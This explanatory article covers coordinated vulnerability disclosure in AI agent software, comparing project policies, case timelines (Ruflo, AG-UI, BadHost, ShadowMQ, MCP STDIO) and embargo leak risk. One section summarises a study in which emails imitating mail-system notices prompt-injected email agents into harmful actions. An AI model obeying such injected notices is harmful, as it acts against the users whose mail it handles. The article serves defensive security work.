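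A vague report tends to get stuck when a maintainer tries to reproduce the flaw. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in the Paperclip agent platform that let outsiders run commands in two of its deployment modes. If a report didn't name the mode, a maintainer might test the right version in another one, see nothing wrong and close the report.

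A flaw in AgentAPI shows how the process works when the reporter and the developers both do their part. AgentAPI lets other programs control coding assistants such as Claude Code through a web interface, normally on the user's own machine. It didn't properly check which website a request came from, so a malicious page open in the user's browser could access the assistant. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-59956*, Evan Harris of mcpsec.dev reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and the developers released a fixed version 19 days later, on 13 August. The NIST entry links to the code change, the discussion of it, the release notes and the advisory, so anyone can retrace the repair.

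Two international standards describe the same work for organisations of any size. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work, from checking a report and finding the cause to testing the fix. Both are voluntary and written on the assumption that someone has the job of following them, which is often untrue of a project that two people run in their spare time.

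### Why 90 days?

Neither standard sets a deadline for publishing the details. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It tells vendors at the start that it will publish after 90 days, even if there is no fix. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can update. It may extend the 90 days by two weeks if a fix is nearly ready, but it allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally waits 45 days before publishing.

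The main argument for a deadline is that without one, a vendor can postpone a fix indefinitely while users remain exposed and uninformed. An unpublished flaw also doesn't stay secret for long if other people are looking for the same mistake. For example, X41 D-Sec and nic-lovin found BadHost independently. The arguments against a deadline are that a fixed date suits companies with paid staff better than volunteers, and that publishing without a fix may expose users who cannot protect themselves. A reporter can address much of this by extending the deadline for maintainers who are visibly working on the problem.

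Open-source projects also have the problem that their fixes are usually public before most users have installed them. Anyone watching the code can see, for example, that a maintainer has added a missing permission check, and can work out what an attacker could do without it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release faster. If he is right, the time between the first public sign of a fix and its release matters more than whether the embargo lasts 45 or 90 days.

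### What three agent projects ask of reporters

The written policies of agent projects differ most in what they exclude. In 2025, AutoGPT's SECURITY.md had the most specific timeline of the three policies. The project promised to acknowledge reports within 14 business days and asked reporters to allow 90 days for a fix, then 30 more for users to update. The policy covered only the latest code and excluded the "classic" folder, which holds the original program that made AutoGPT famous, so people who still run that program can't expect fixes.

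Under LangChain's policy in early 2025, reporters submitted vulnerabilities through the bounty platform huntr, so their reports reached the maintainers through huntr's staff and on its timetable. The policy excluded LangChain's experimental package. Reports about code whose documentation already carried a security warning were unlikely to earn a bounty, though the maintainers decided each case separately. These rules kept the maintainers from paying for reports of known risks, such as a code-execution tool running code, but gave testers little reason to look for unexpected flaws in some of the most dangerous parts of the software.

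In early 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers expected more from reporters. They asked for steps to reproduce the flaw, proof of its impact and advice on how to fix it, and gave low priority to reports that lacked them. They said they did this because of the number of reports people were producing with AI scanners. They offered no bounty. They excluded prompt injection on its own, though one that bypassed one of OpenClaw's own permission checks could still qualify. They also excluded installations that an owner had exposed to the internet against their advice.

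The exclusions may matter more to a reporter than the promised response time, because a correct report about an excluded part can still lead to no fix, advisory or CVE identifier.

### Ruflo: a fix within hours

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, coordinates groups of agents and has more than 67,000 stars on GitHub. All of its agents' actions pass through the MCP bridge, a component that offers 233 tools, including one that runs commands. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* explains that Ruflo's default container settings exposed this bridge on all of the machine's network interfaces and required no login. Anyone who could reach it could run commands, read the owner's keys for model providers and start agents at the owner's expense.

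Noma Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI systems, reported the flaw on 30 June 2026. The report included a working demonstration, according to ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, which also says that a patch followed within 24 hours. Forkast reports that Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, merged the fix within hours. The later dates come from Forkast and the CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026):

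| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Noma reports the flaw and Cohen merges a fix | 0 |
| 1 July | Ruflo's advisory appears on GitHub | 1 |
| 6 July | GitHub reserves CVE-2026-59726 | 6 |
| 9 July | The CVE record appears, with a score of 10 | 9 |
| 29 July | Noma publishes its detailed account | 29 |

This was quick partly because Noma had demonstrated the flaw, so Cohen did not have to reproduce it from a description. The mistake was also largely in a settings file, so the repair did not require a redesign. Finally, Cohen could approve the repair without waiting for a committee or an upstream project.

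The CVE identifier took the longest. For eight days, a company could read about the flaw on GitHub but not find it by searching CVE records. The record does not show when Cohen requested the number, so either Cohen or GitHub may have caused the delay. About an hour after the record appeared, CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, that an attacker could automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give total control. The record doesn't credit Noma or anyone else with the discovery, although the CVE format has a place for this.

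Noma waited four weeks before publishing its full account, a delay similar to Project Zero's extra 30 days. The wait probably protected users less than it seems to, because the public code change showed what had been wrong and Cohen's release notes named the unprotected entry point. An attacker needed little more, since a single web request could run a command. Updating alone was not enough for exposed installations, so Noma advised their owners to replace their keys, rebuild their containers and check the agents' stored memory, which an attacker could have altered.

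### AG-UI: an advisory before the fix

AG-UI, short for Agent–User Interaction, is an open protocol that connects agents to the applications people use them in. Developers who adopt it in a web application often install its TypeScript client, which receives the agent's messages and keeps track of each run. On 1 November 2026, five CVE records appeared for versions 0.0.1 to 0.0.58 of that client. CodeReport Global's *AG-UI Client CVEs* (2026), written three days later, lists two as fixed and three as open:

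| What goes wrong | CVE identifier | CVSS score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A redirect can send private information to another server | CVE-2026-120233 | 5.3 | No released fix |
| A huge error message can use up memory | CVE-2026-120234 | 4.3 | No released fix |
| A message that never ends can use up resources | CVE-2026-120235 | 4.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 |
| The client does not properly check messages in a compact binary format | CVE-2026-120236 | 6.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 |
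| A paused run with no time limit can wait forever | CVE-2026-120237 | 4.3 | No released fix |

The evidence for the last column is second-hand. CodeReport Global took the version range and scores of two flaws from the official CVE records, but the status of all five comes from a report by the security firm Brandefense, dated the day the records appeared. According to that report, the maintainers had not yet accepted the proposed fixes for the three open flaws.

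If this is correct, the process stalled between the patch and the release. Socket, which monitors open-source packages, lists two maintainers for the client and 779,128 downloads a week. The two maintainers may well have had more urgent work than three medium-severity flaws. But the proposed fixes were already public, so an attacker could have learned of the flaws without the CVE records. By then, an announcement probably helped users more than attackers, because users could start protecting themselves. CodeReport Global suggests connecting only to approved servers, limiting the size of error messages and setting a time limit for every pause.

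The version range ends at 0.0.58 even for the three flaws with no released fix. The current version in early November was 1.0.3, so a scanner that compares version numbers will report it as unaffected, though it may still contain those flaws. The 1.0 release may have removed them without anyone recording it, but it is just as possible that whoever wrote the records listed only the versions they had tested.

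Even the two completed fixes came with a large upgrade. CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0* calls the new version "fully backwards compatible", but CodeReport Global warns of changes in how the client orders and assigns updates, and tells developers to repeat their tests. Cautious companies often put off such upgrades. The developers of Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework, avoided this problem when they fixed a flaw in their own AG-UI connection in July. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), the flaw could let a tool call supplied by the user's side run when it should not have. They released the fix in both 1.107.1 and 2.5.0, so users of the older series did not have to move to the new one.

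### Email agents: 67 reports and 22 acknowledgements

Reports about prompt injection seem to fare worse, because there is often no faulty line to correct. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, studied agents that read and send email. They sent messages that imitated technical notices from a mail system, so that a harmful action looked like routine maintenance to the model. This worked in 353 of 480 controlled trials and, after an average of about two attempts, on all 63 applications they tested. They used their own accounts and invented mail throughout, then contacted the vendors:

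| | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 | 29% |
| Total | 67 | 22 | 33% |

Four frameworks are too few to show that frameworks in general respond better than applications. Popular frameworks may just be more likely to have someone who reads security reports. Wu and colleagues say the reports that had not led to a CVE identifier were under review or being repaired, but they received only 22 formal acknowledgements, so it is hard to know how many of the other 45 vendors were doing anything.

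The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper was published. The paper cites web pages accessed in August 2026, so it came out that month at the earliest. A CVE identifier means that a CNA accepted the report, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to fix the flaw.

The repair is also harder than closing a port. Standard defences that reword the prompt or mark outside text left the attack success rate above 71%. Wu and colleagues built a prototype that verifies the notice with the mail server, then checks that the proposed action fits the user's request. It blocked all 480 attacks. They designed it for their own attack, so other attacks may do better, but the approach is sound because the decision no longer depends on the model's judgement of a stranger's email. Each vendor would have to build such a check into its product.

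### When nobody can or will fix it

If a project has no private contact, the reporter can open a public issue that asks for one without giving details of the flaw. The package index or commit history may also contain a maintainer's email address. If these fail, a national response centre or the CERT Coordination Center may be able to reach someone. A dated record of each attempt helps because a CNA or a reader may later ask whether the maintainers had a fair chance to respond.

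A project with no working release process can leave users exposed even after its maintainers have accepted a fix. Most people install packages from an index such as PyPI or npm, so they do not get the fix until someone publishes a new version. The reporter can write and test the patch but cannot publish it under the project's name. If no release follows, the advisory can at least link to the corrected code so that users with the necessary skill can install it directly.

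An abandoned project may never get a fixed version, so the best advice is to stop using it. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-vrpv-vw92-328g* (2025) reproduces a notice for one such package, outside AI, that contained an old copy of a video-downloading program. The notice states that the package is abandoned and has no patched release, and it advises users to get the program elsewhere. Such a notice is still useful because scanners can use it to warn people who installed the package years ago and forgot about it.

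Maintainers also can't prevent a CVE by ignoring a report. Only they can publish an advisory from their GitHub repository, but a reporter can ask another CNA for a CVE identifier. A GCVE (2026) entry shows that the security company VulnCheck reserved an identifier for a flaw in the open-source tool CodexBar on 27 May 2026 and published the record five days later.

A CVE can appear even after the maintainer has rejected the report. The agent project openagents has a function for testing model connections that outsiders could use to make the server contact an address of their choice. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86237*, a copy of the record kept by Croatia's national response centre, notes that the maintainer closed the report as inapplicable, that the same code was still in a later release, and that neighbouring functions do check for an administrator. The last detail helps readers judge the disagreement,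 but a published record does not prove the maintainer wrong.

The last resort is full disclosure, publishing the details with no fix available. Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard defended this in *Cursor 0day* (July 2026), about a flaw in the commercial coding assistant Cursor that, in Portnoy's view, nobody seemed interested in fixing. Wu and colleagues instead withheld the vendors' names and the CVE identifiers to protect people using unrepaired products. The better choice depends largely on what users could do with the information. Someone who knows a particular assistant is unsafe can stop opening untrusted projects in it. Users of email agents do not need the names, because every application in the study failed and users can already withdraw their agent's permission to send or delete mail.

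## How is one flaw disclosed to many projects?

When several projects have the same flaw, each has to go through those nine steps, and some will finish months before others. Cohen could fix Ruflo within hours because no other project had to be ready at the same time. If a second framework had contained the same mistake, Cohen's public code change would have shown attackers what to look for there. A researcher who knows of several affected projects has to decide which to tell, in what order, and whether to ask the quickest to hold back its fix until the slowest is ready.

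Asking a project to hold back its fix until an embargo ends can be awkward. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, found KRACK, a flaw in the encryption that protects most Wi-Fi networks. The developers of the OpenBSD operating system released their fix at the end of August, about seven weeks before Vanhoef published the details, while many other vendors were still working on theirs. Vanhoef had agreed to the early release, but later decided to tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to the end of the embargo.

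### The chance of a leak

Every project that hears of a flaw early can protect its users, but its staff can also give the secret away, perhaps by sending a message to the wrong list or running a test in public. Suppose a researcher tells 30 parties, and each has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw before the agreed date. Each party then has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, and the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the power of 30:

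Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^30 = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, or 26%

The 1% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Parties told | At least one leak, if each has a 1% chance | At least one leak, if each has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

The calculation also assumes that every party is equally careful, although one may be two volunteers and another a company where 200 people can read the report. It leaves out the chance that someone else finds the flaw. It also treats the leaks as independent, which they may not be if all 30 parties use the same mailing list. Leaks with a common cause tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 26% if each party's risk is still 1%.

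The risk of a leak depends as much on the length of the embargo as on the number of parties. If each party has a 1% chance of leaking in any one month, a three-month embargo with 30 parties has about a 60% chance of failing. Waiting for the slowest project therefore increases the risk for all the others.

The same arithmetic helps with deciding whether to tell one more party. Adding a 31st raises the chance of a leak by about 0.7 percentage points. That small added risk is worth taking for a popular project that can have a fix ready on the day the flaw is made public, but not for a company that can't act on the early notice.

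Some projects have rules for who gets advance notice. vLLM's security policy offers it to organisations that ship or use the model server and have a large internal deployment, an established security team or a record of active contributions. The vulnerability team considers each applicant separately, and may remove a member that releases a fix or any other information before the flaw is public. These criteria suit companies that run vLLM better than projects such as SGLang, which copied part of vLLM's code. Some maintainers of very widely used software distrust such lists altogether, because someone has to decide which companies and governments deserve to know first, and because they expect any list for software so widely used to leak.

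### When does a neutral coordinator help?

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes guidelines for disclosure involving several parties. FIRST advises vendors to find contacts at other organisations before an emergency, know whose code they use and who uses theirs, keep everyone informed when the schedule changes, and be ready to respond if the flaw becomes public early. It also advises using a coordinator where appropriate.

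The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done this work since 1988. For a long time its staff mostly passed messages between the parties by email. In 2020 CERT/CC introduced the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where everyone invited to a case can discuss it together. Each vendor can record whether its product is affected, and the public notice that follows can list the vendors' answers. A reporter can stay anonymous by opening an account with an email address and username that do not identify them, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

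CISA sponsored VINCE while the university hosted it. On 17 September 2026, CISA moved its own work to a successor, VINCE-NT, which it runs itself. The promised improvements include better support for cases with many parties (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). VINCE-NT also uses more exact terms for whether a product is affected, closer to those in CVE records (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Because a single store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target, the platform's own security matters. French asked CISA about its security improvements but had received no answer by publication.

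A coordinator is most useful when the affected projects compete, when the reporter cannot find the right people, or when everyone agrees there is a flaw but each expects someone else to fix it. A coordinator can also help if the reporter sells a security product and the maintainers suspect that the disclosure timetable was chosen to suit a marketing campaign. For two projects whose maintainers already know each other, a coordinator may only add delay and one more party that knows about the unfixed flaw. Projects outside the United States may hesitate to send unfixed flaws to a platform run by a US government agency.

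Industry groups began offering similar help in 2026, mainly because AI tools were producing more reports than maintainers could handle. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites with the group's open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. Akrites' backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Red Hat, all of which make or ship software with one of the flaws described below. Akrites has a shared response team and a standard disclosure process, and was due to start accepting reports in September, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026).

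A second coalition, Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, which would protect users of those versions earlier than everyone else. If all of Athena's members, about two dozen companies, saw a report, the 1% assumption would give a 21% chance of a leak.

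The US government has its own programme, Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts doubted its larger promises but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

All of this came too late for the three flaws that spread most widely through agent software. In their accounts of those cases, the security firms do not mention a neutral coordinator, and each firm chose its own way to disclose.

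### ShadowMQ: one project after another

Oligo did not start with a list of affected projects. It reported the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack before it looked for the same thing in other model servers. Lumelsky gives the months in which the vendors responded, but not the dates of Oligo's reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Meta fixes Llama Stack |
| May 2025 | vLLM's flaw becomes public, with the newer engine as the remedy |
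| May 2025 | NVIDIA adds a message check to TensorRT-LLM |
| June 2025 | Modular fixes Max Server |
| 13 November 2025 | Oligo publishes the common pattern and names six projects |

This route kept each embargo small. Meta's staff did not need to know about NVIDIA's flaw, and a leak at one company would not directly have exposed the rest. But every fix was also a clue that other projects might have the same flaw. For seven months after Meta's public change, anyone could have checked the code of other model servers for the same mistake. The clue was stronger after May 2025, because the first line of the file in SGLang credits vLLM. Oligo did not publicly warn SGLang's users until November.

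Oligo could have kept all the fixes secret until the last was ready, but only by asking Meta to leave its users exposed for over a year. A better compromise would have been to search for the pattern as soon as Meta confirmed it, then tell all the affected projects together, though Oligo may not have had the staff to search that quickly. If each of six parties had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the overall risk of a leak would be about 6%.

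By November, four of the six projects had a remedy. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the problem but only partly fixed it, and Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve. Lumelsky implies that Oligo had also told Microsoft, but does not describe a reply.

### BadHost: the upstream project first

X41 D-Sec found BadHost while auditing vLLM, but the faulty code was in Starlette, so it went to Starlette's maintainers. The dates up to 22 May come from X41 D-Sec's advisory:

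| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | X41 finds the flaw | – |
| 4 February | X41 contacts the maintainers and supplies a demonstration | 0 |
| 5 February | The maintainers reply | 1 |
| 1 March | The maintainers propose a patch | 25 |
| 21 May | Starlette 1.0.1 comes out with the fix | 106 |
| 22 May | X41 publishes its advisory | 107 |
| 26 May | OSTIF publishes a fuller account | 111 |

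The maintainers proposed a patch in less than four weeks, but it wasn't released for another 81 days. X41 gives no reason for the delay in its timeline. An embargo may reasonably continue after a patch is ready, because downstream projects may need time to prepare. If that was the plan, vLLM would have been the obvious project to include, since X41 was auditing it. But vLLM published the advisory about its own key check on 2 June, 11 days after X41's, according to a notice from CERT.UG, Uganda's national response team.

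Lack of time is the more likely explanation. Trylesinski writes that everyone in the maintainers' internal discussion had a full-time job and worked on the projects in their free time. X41's first message set a deadline of roughly a month and offered a joint call within days, which Trylesinski thought more suitable for a company with security staff on call. X41 relaxed the deadline when the maintainers objected. OSTIF also describes a long process in which many parties contacted the maintainer, who had a large backlog of other security reports. Lack of time fits the dates better than a planned delay for downstream projects, though none of this proves why the patch waited until that particular week in May.

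Near the end, X41 suggested publishing the advisory before the patch was out. Trylesinski calls this "horrible practice" because attackers would learn of the flaw while users could only wait. But users could have done more than wait. X41's advisory recommends that they place a suitable proxy in front of their applications and that developers switch their checks to the path as it arrived. Most users would probably not have done either, though, and installing a fixed version is much easier, so the maintainers were right to want the patch out first.

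However, they could not be sure the flaw would stay secret, because nic-lovin had also reported it to them in February, at about the same time as X41.

It is unclear which downstream projects knew beforehand. X41's advisory mentions some with vulnerable checks, so X41 had identified those by 22 May. OSTIF writes that it and X41 were still looking for affected projects and notifying them, but it does not list those projects or say when they were notified. vLLM's maintainers probably knew early, because the flaw was found in an audit of their code, but there is no public record of a warning.

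Companies further downstream had to act after the details were public. Anyscale (2026), which sells a platform for running AI programs across many machines, published a bulletin telling customers to install the new Starlette and rebuild their applications. The bulletin is numbered 260528, so it probably appeared on 28 May, a week after the fix.

OSTIF has not published a formal review of the process, but its post shows that releasing a fix was not enough, because users updated slowly and researchers kept finding vulnerable live services. OSTIF also asked readers to donate to the maintainer, whose one fix had saved many other projects from making their own. It expects similar mistakes to recur, so it advises developers to stop using the rebuilt address in security checks even after updating.

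A page that OSTIF links to for an explanation of the flaw is more critical, saying that the maintainers released the fix quietly, without warning the wider community. The "medium" score of 6.5 in Starlette's advisory did not help. X41 scored the flaw 7 using version 4 of CVSS, which rates harm to the vulnerable component separately from harm to other systems. X41 entered no harm to Starlette and high harm to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems. A downstream developer learns more from those two ratings than from the 6.5.

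The complaint about a missing warning is reasonable, but two or three volunteers could hardly have contacted every project that depends on Starlette. X41 and OSTIF were better placed to give warnings, and could have used the 81 days to alert the few popular projects in which X41 confirmed a vulnerable check, if X41 had found them in time. If they had alerted ten projects and each had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the added risk of a leak would have been about 10%, but those projects could have published their own fixes on the same day as Starlette.

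### MCP STDIO: more than 30 reports

OX Security also tried upstream first, repeatedly asking Anthropic to change the MCP libraries so that every project using them would be protected. Anthropic declined, describing the behaviour as expected. OX then told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and OX says Anthropic did not object.

Because no upstream fix was coming, OX Security had to persuade each project separately. It says it made more than 30 disclosures. Its advisory covers 30 recipients: 14 products it names as vulnerable, three whose names it withholds, and 13 projects or companies that rejected the report.

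OX published its findings in April 2026, but neither its main post nor its advisory says when it reported the flaw to each project. Oligo gave the months of its reports, and X41 gave the exact days. The only clue to OX's timing is the identifier for GPT Researcher, CVE-2025-65720, which suggests that this case had begun by the end of 2025. Without the other dates, readers can't tell whether a maintainer who had no fix in April had ignored OX for months or had only just heard from it.

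OX's status table lists only three of ten products as patched, one as having added a warning, and the other six as just "reported". Some of those six may have fixed the flaw without telling OX, but the table still gives little evidence that more reports lead to more fixes. Maintainers who hear that the protocol's creator considers the behaviour normal have a reason not to fix it.

### Which approach protected the most projects?

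| | ShadowMQ | BadHost | MCP STDIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned before publication | At least five of six projects | Starlette; no public list of others | More than 30 projects and companies |
| Fixes ready on the day | Four of six | One, which protects any application that installs it | At most three of the ten products in OX's table |
| Left exposed | SGLang and Sarathi-Serve | Unknown, but includes vulnerable applications that had not updated | At least six of the ten, and probably the three unnamed products |
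| Time from first known step | 13 months from the first fix | 107 days from the first report | Unknown |

ShadowMQ had the highest share of projects with a fix, at four out of six. But Oligo named only the projects it had examined, and it published after most of them had fixed the flaw. A firm can raise this share by waiting longer to publish, but users of the slower projects remain at risk without knowing it in the meantime.

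BadHost had only one fix when it was disclosed, but that fix could protect far more applications than all the ShadowMQ patches together. Disclosure of a flaw in a shared package clearly has to start with the upstream project. The failure was releasing the fix only one day before the details, which gave downstream companies almost no time to rebuild their products.

OX warned the most projects but had the smallest share repaired, more because of the kind of flaw it had found than because of its method. Oligo could show vendors that strangers might send code to an open socket, and most of them accepted that this needed changing. OX was asking maintainers to restrict a feature that the library's creator defended. Telling them all at once through a platform such as VINCE might still have been better than telling them separately, since a maintainer who could see other projects preparing a repair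 would have found the report harder to dismiss.

### Leaving out the names of unfixed projects

OX withheld the names of three products but named Langflow, Agent Zero and others for which it listed no fix. It also blacked out a word in one entry, apparently the type of file an attacker would upload. OX did not explain in its advisory why it treated the three products differently. Their maintainers may have asked for more time, which would be a good reason, but users of the named products might then wonder why their own maintainers did not get the same treatment.

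Withholding an open-source project's name protects it only a little once the pattern of the flaw is public. OX's advisory identifies the library function that the commands pass through, and anyone can search public code for programs that call it. Withholding the name protects a product better if its source code is private. In either case, users who don't know the product is affected lose the chance to disconnect it from the internet, so there should be a date after which the name is no longer withheld.

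Oligo named both projects in which the flaw remained unfixed. For SGLang, Lumelsky also reproduced a list of 24 companies and universities that the project's own page presents as users, including xAI, LinkedIn and MIT. The list was already public and was meant to show how serious the flaw was, but it didn't help anyone protect a server, and an attacker could have used it to choose a target. Naming SGLang itself was much easier to justify, because its users could act without a patch. Lumelsky advised them to limit the network addresses on which the sockets accept connections and to require authentication. A researcher who can't offer users such a measure has more reason to withhold the project's name.

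### Publishing detection tools with the advisory

X41's advisory did not name the popular projects with vulnerable checks. But the BadHost website went online the same day with a scanner, and X41 also published rules for finding those checks in source code. Anyone could run the rules on public repositories and identify many of the unnamed projects. Trylesinski objected to the website, including its logo and "Internet-wide scanner", and to the negative attention it brought to a volunteer project.

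A scanner that tests any address on the internet is useful to both attackers and defenders. X41's scanner probably gave attackers little extra help, because the attack needs only one malformed header and X41's advisory already contained a demonstration. It saved defenders a lot of work, because a company with hundreds of services could find the exposed ones without reading the code of each. For a flaw that takes weeks to exploit, a public scanner could save attackers much more work, so it would be wiser to give the tool to affected projects first and publish it after they have had time to update.

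Source-code rules favour defenders somewhat more, because companies can also run them on private code that attackers cannot see. Log checks favour defenders most, because normally only a server's owner has the logs. The page that OSTIF links to includes instructions for operators to search their logs for malformed Host headers and for requests where the path the application recorded does not match the code that ran. The same search can reveal attacks from before the advisory, including any during the 81 days when the patch was waiting.

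The three firms differed in who could use these tools. X41's scanner and rules were free. Lumelsky explained how anyone can recognise an exposed ZeroMQ socket, but presented Oligo's own product as the way to detect the unsafe loading step in a running program. OX offered general advice to everyone, but built its check for unsafe MCP settings into its commercial platform. A volunteer maintainer who needs to find the same mistake in a second project is unlikely to buy either product.

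## Who decides whether it is a vulnerability, and who must fix it?

OX reported STDIO behaviour that the maintainers of 13 projects, including Anthropic's MCP, declined to treat as a vulnerability. They considered it normal for their software to start whatever program its configuration names. Maintainers decide first in such a dispute, but their decision isn't final. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may still assign an identifier, and since September 2026 European Union law has required companies to report some attacks on their products, even if the upstream maintainers don't consider the flaw a vulnerability.

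### OX's case for safer libraries

OX Security bases its argument on 14 products whose developers made the same mistake in separate code. Two of those teams had seen the danger and added a check that failed. If so many people misuse an interface in the same way, its designer can prevent the mistake more easily than they can. OX Security adds that the library gives developers no warning, because a call with a fixed command looks much like one with a stranger's command. In its main post, OX Security argues that one change to the official libraries would instantly protect every project that uses them.

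flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides strongly with OX, lists four changes that OX proposed and Anthropic declined:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest-only execution | The library starts only tool servers described in a prepared file | Someone still has to control who can write the file |
| A list of permitted commands | The library blocks high-risk programs by default | Many ordinary tool servers start through programs that can run other code |
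| A "dangerous mode" | Developers must set a flag before using a command that can vary | The library cannot tell a varying command from a fixed one |
| Marketplace verification | Directories accept only tool servers signed by an identified developer | It does not stop a stranger from entering a command in a settings page |

OX's own evidence counts against the second proposal, because a list in the library could fail for the same reason that Flowise's similar list did. OX takes Flowise's failure as proof that applications can't solve the problem alone.

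The flag is more promising because a reviewer would notice the name OX suggested, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, and a scanner could easily find it. But a developer who wants users to add their own tool servers would probably just set the flag. Users would also have to wait for each application to adopt the new library, so "instantly" is too strong.

### The maintainers' case

According to OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic told OX that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain's maintainers said it is "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs". FastMCP's maintainers said the transport "spawns a subprocess by design", meaning it starts another program.

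The argument for this position is that software for starting programs has to accept a program's name. In code quoted by Cantina, a security company, the Python library describes the relevant field as "The executable to run to start the server". The TypeScript version launches the program without a shell, so it avoids the mistake in the invented `count_lines` tool. Neither library can identify which programs a company has written as tool servers. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks describes the maintainers' main concern as flexibility, since a universal standard should not restrict what developers build.

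Calling STDIO a "secure default" also makes more sense if the danger is an outsider contacting the tool server, because a server that uses STDIO doesn't need to open a network port. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because it limits access to the application that started them. That limit doesn't help when the outsider can choose the command that starts the server.

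The MCP project has applied its principle to its own software. MCP Inspector, its debugging tool, once let anyone who could reach its proxy start programs over STDIO without logging in. The project accepted this as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, and added authentication to the Inspector without changing how the library launches programs. Anthropic now expects other developers to make the same kind of repair.

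Other companies besides Anthropic are involved in these decisions. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) names maintainers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft, counting GitHub as part of Microsoft, have products or projects on OX's list of rejected reports. They therefore have an interest in calling the behaviour normal, but they also know how many working tool servers a restriction could break.

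### The comparison with Git, npm and Jupyter

Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the cloud security software company ARMO, argues in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that OX's definition would classify much of the software programmers ordinarily use as vulnerable. Hirschberg accepts that OX found real flaws in applications, but objects to treating a configuration field as a flaw just because it names a command.

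Jupyter, a tool for running code in notebooks, reads a very similar file to determine which program runs the code. Git, which records changes to source code, can run scripts called hooks after certain actions. The package manager npm can run a script when someone installs a package, and a worm called Shai-Hulud used this to spread through more than 795 packages in 2025. Hirschberg's clearest example is CVE-2024-32002. Git is meant to run hooks, but this flaw let a hostile repository add one of its own.

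Hirschberg proposes comparing what a person has to do before each kind of setting can start a program:

| Setting | What must happen first | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads settings for a folder | The user approves the file, and again after any edit | Strong |
| Tasks in the VS Code editor | The user trusts the folder once | Medium |
| MCP STDIO in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The user approves each server and restarts the application | Medium |
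| npm installation scripts | Nothing, unless the user has turned scripts off | Weak |
| Start-up commands in Dev Containers | Nothing | None |
| Docker command-line plug-ins | Nothing | None |

direnv stores a fingerprint of the approved file, so any edit triggers a new request. Hirschberg suggests that MCP could do something similar.

Hirschberg does agree with OX that these settings need stronger protection, though in every tool and not just MCP. Developers designed all these settings assuming that a person would review them before a program acted on them, but a coding agent can write them itself after reading a hostile web page.

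The comparison is convincing for software on a programmer's own machine. It is weaker for the nine products in which OX found a settings page, because other people may be able to open that page. Jupyter had the same problem because anyone who can use a notebook server can run code on it. From version 4.3, its developers made the server require a token by default, without restricting what notebooks could run. This change supports both Anthropic's view of where the check belongs and OX's view that developers should not have to remember to add it.

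### A user's own file and a stranger's web form

A programmer who adds a tool server to a configuration file on a laptop could already run any program there. The change crosses no trust boundary, so the library has nothing to prevent, and OX's flag would add a line of code without adding any protection.

Suppose a company puts an agent online with a form where any visitor can enter a tool server's command. Even by Anthropic's reasoning, this is a vulnerability in the application. The application's developers have to restrict who can use the form or which servers it offers. The library's designers can make the mistake less likely, but they can't know whether a visitor is an administrator.

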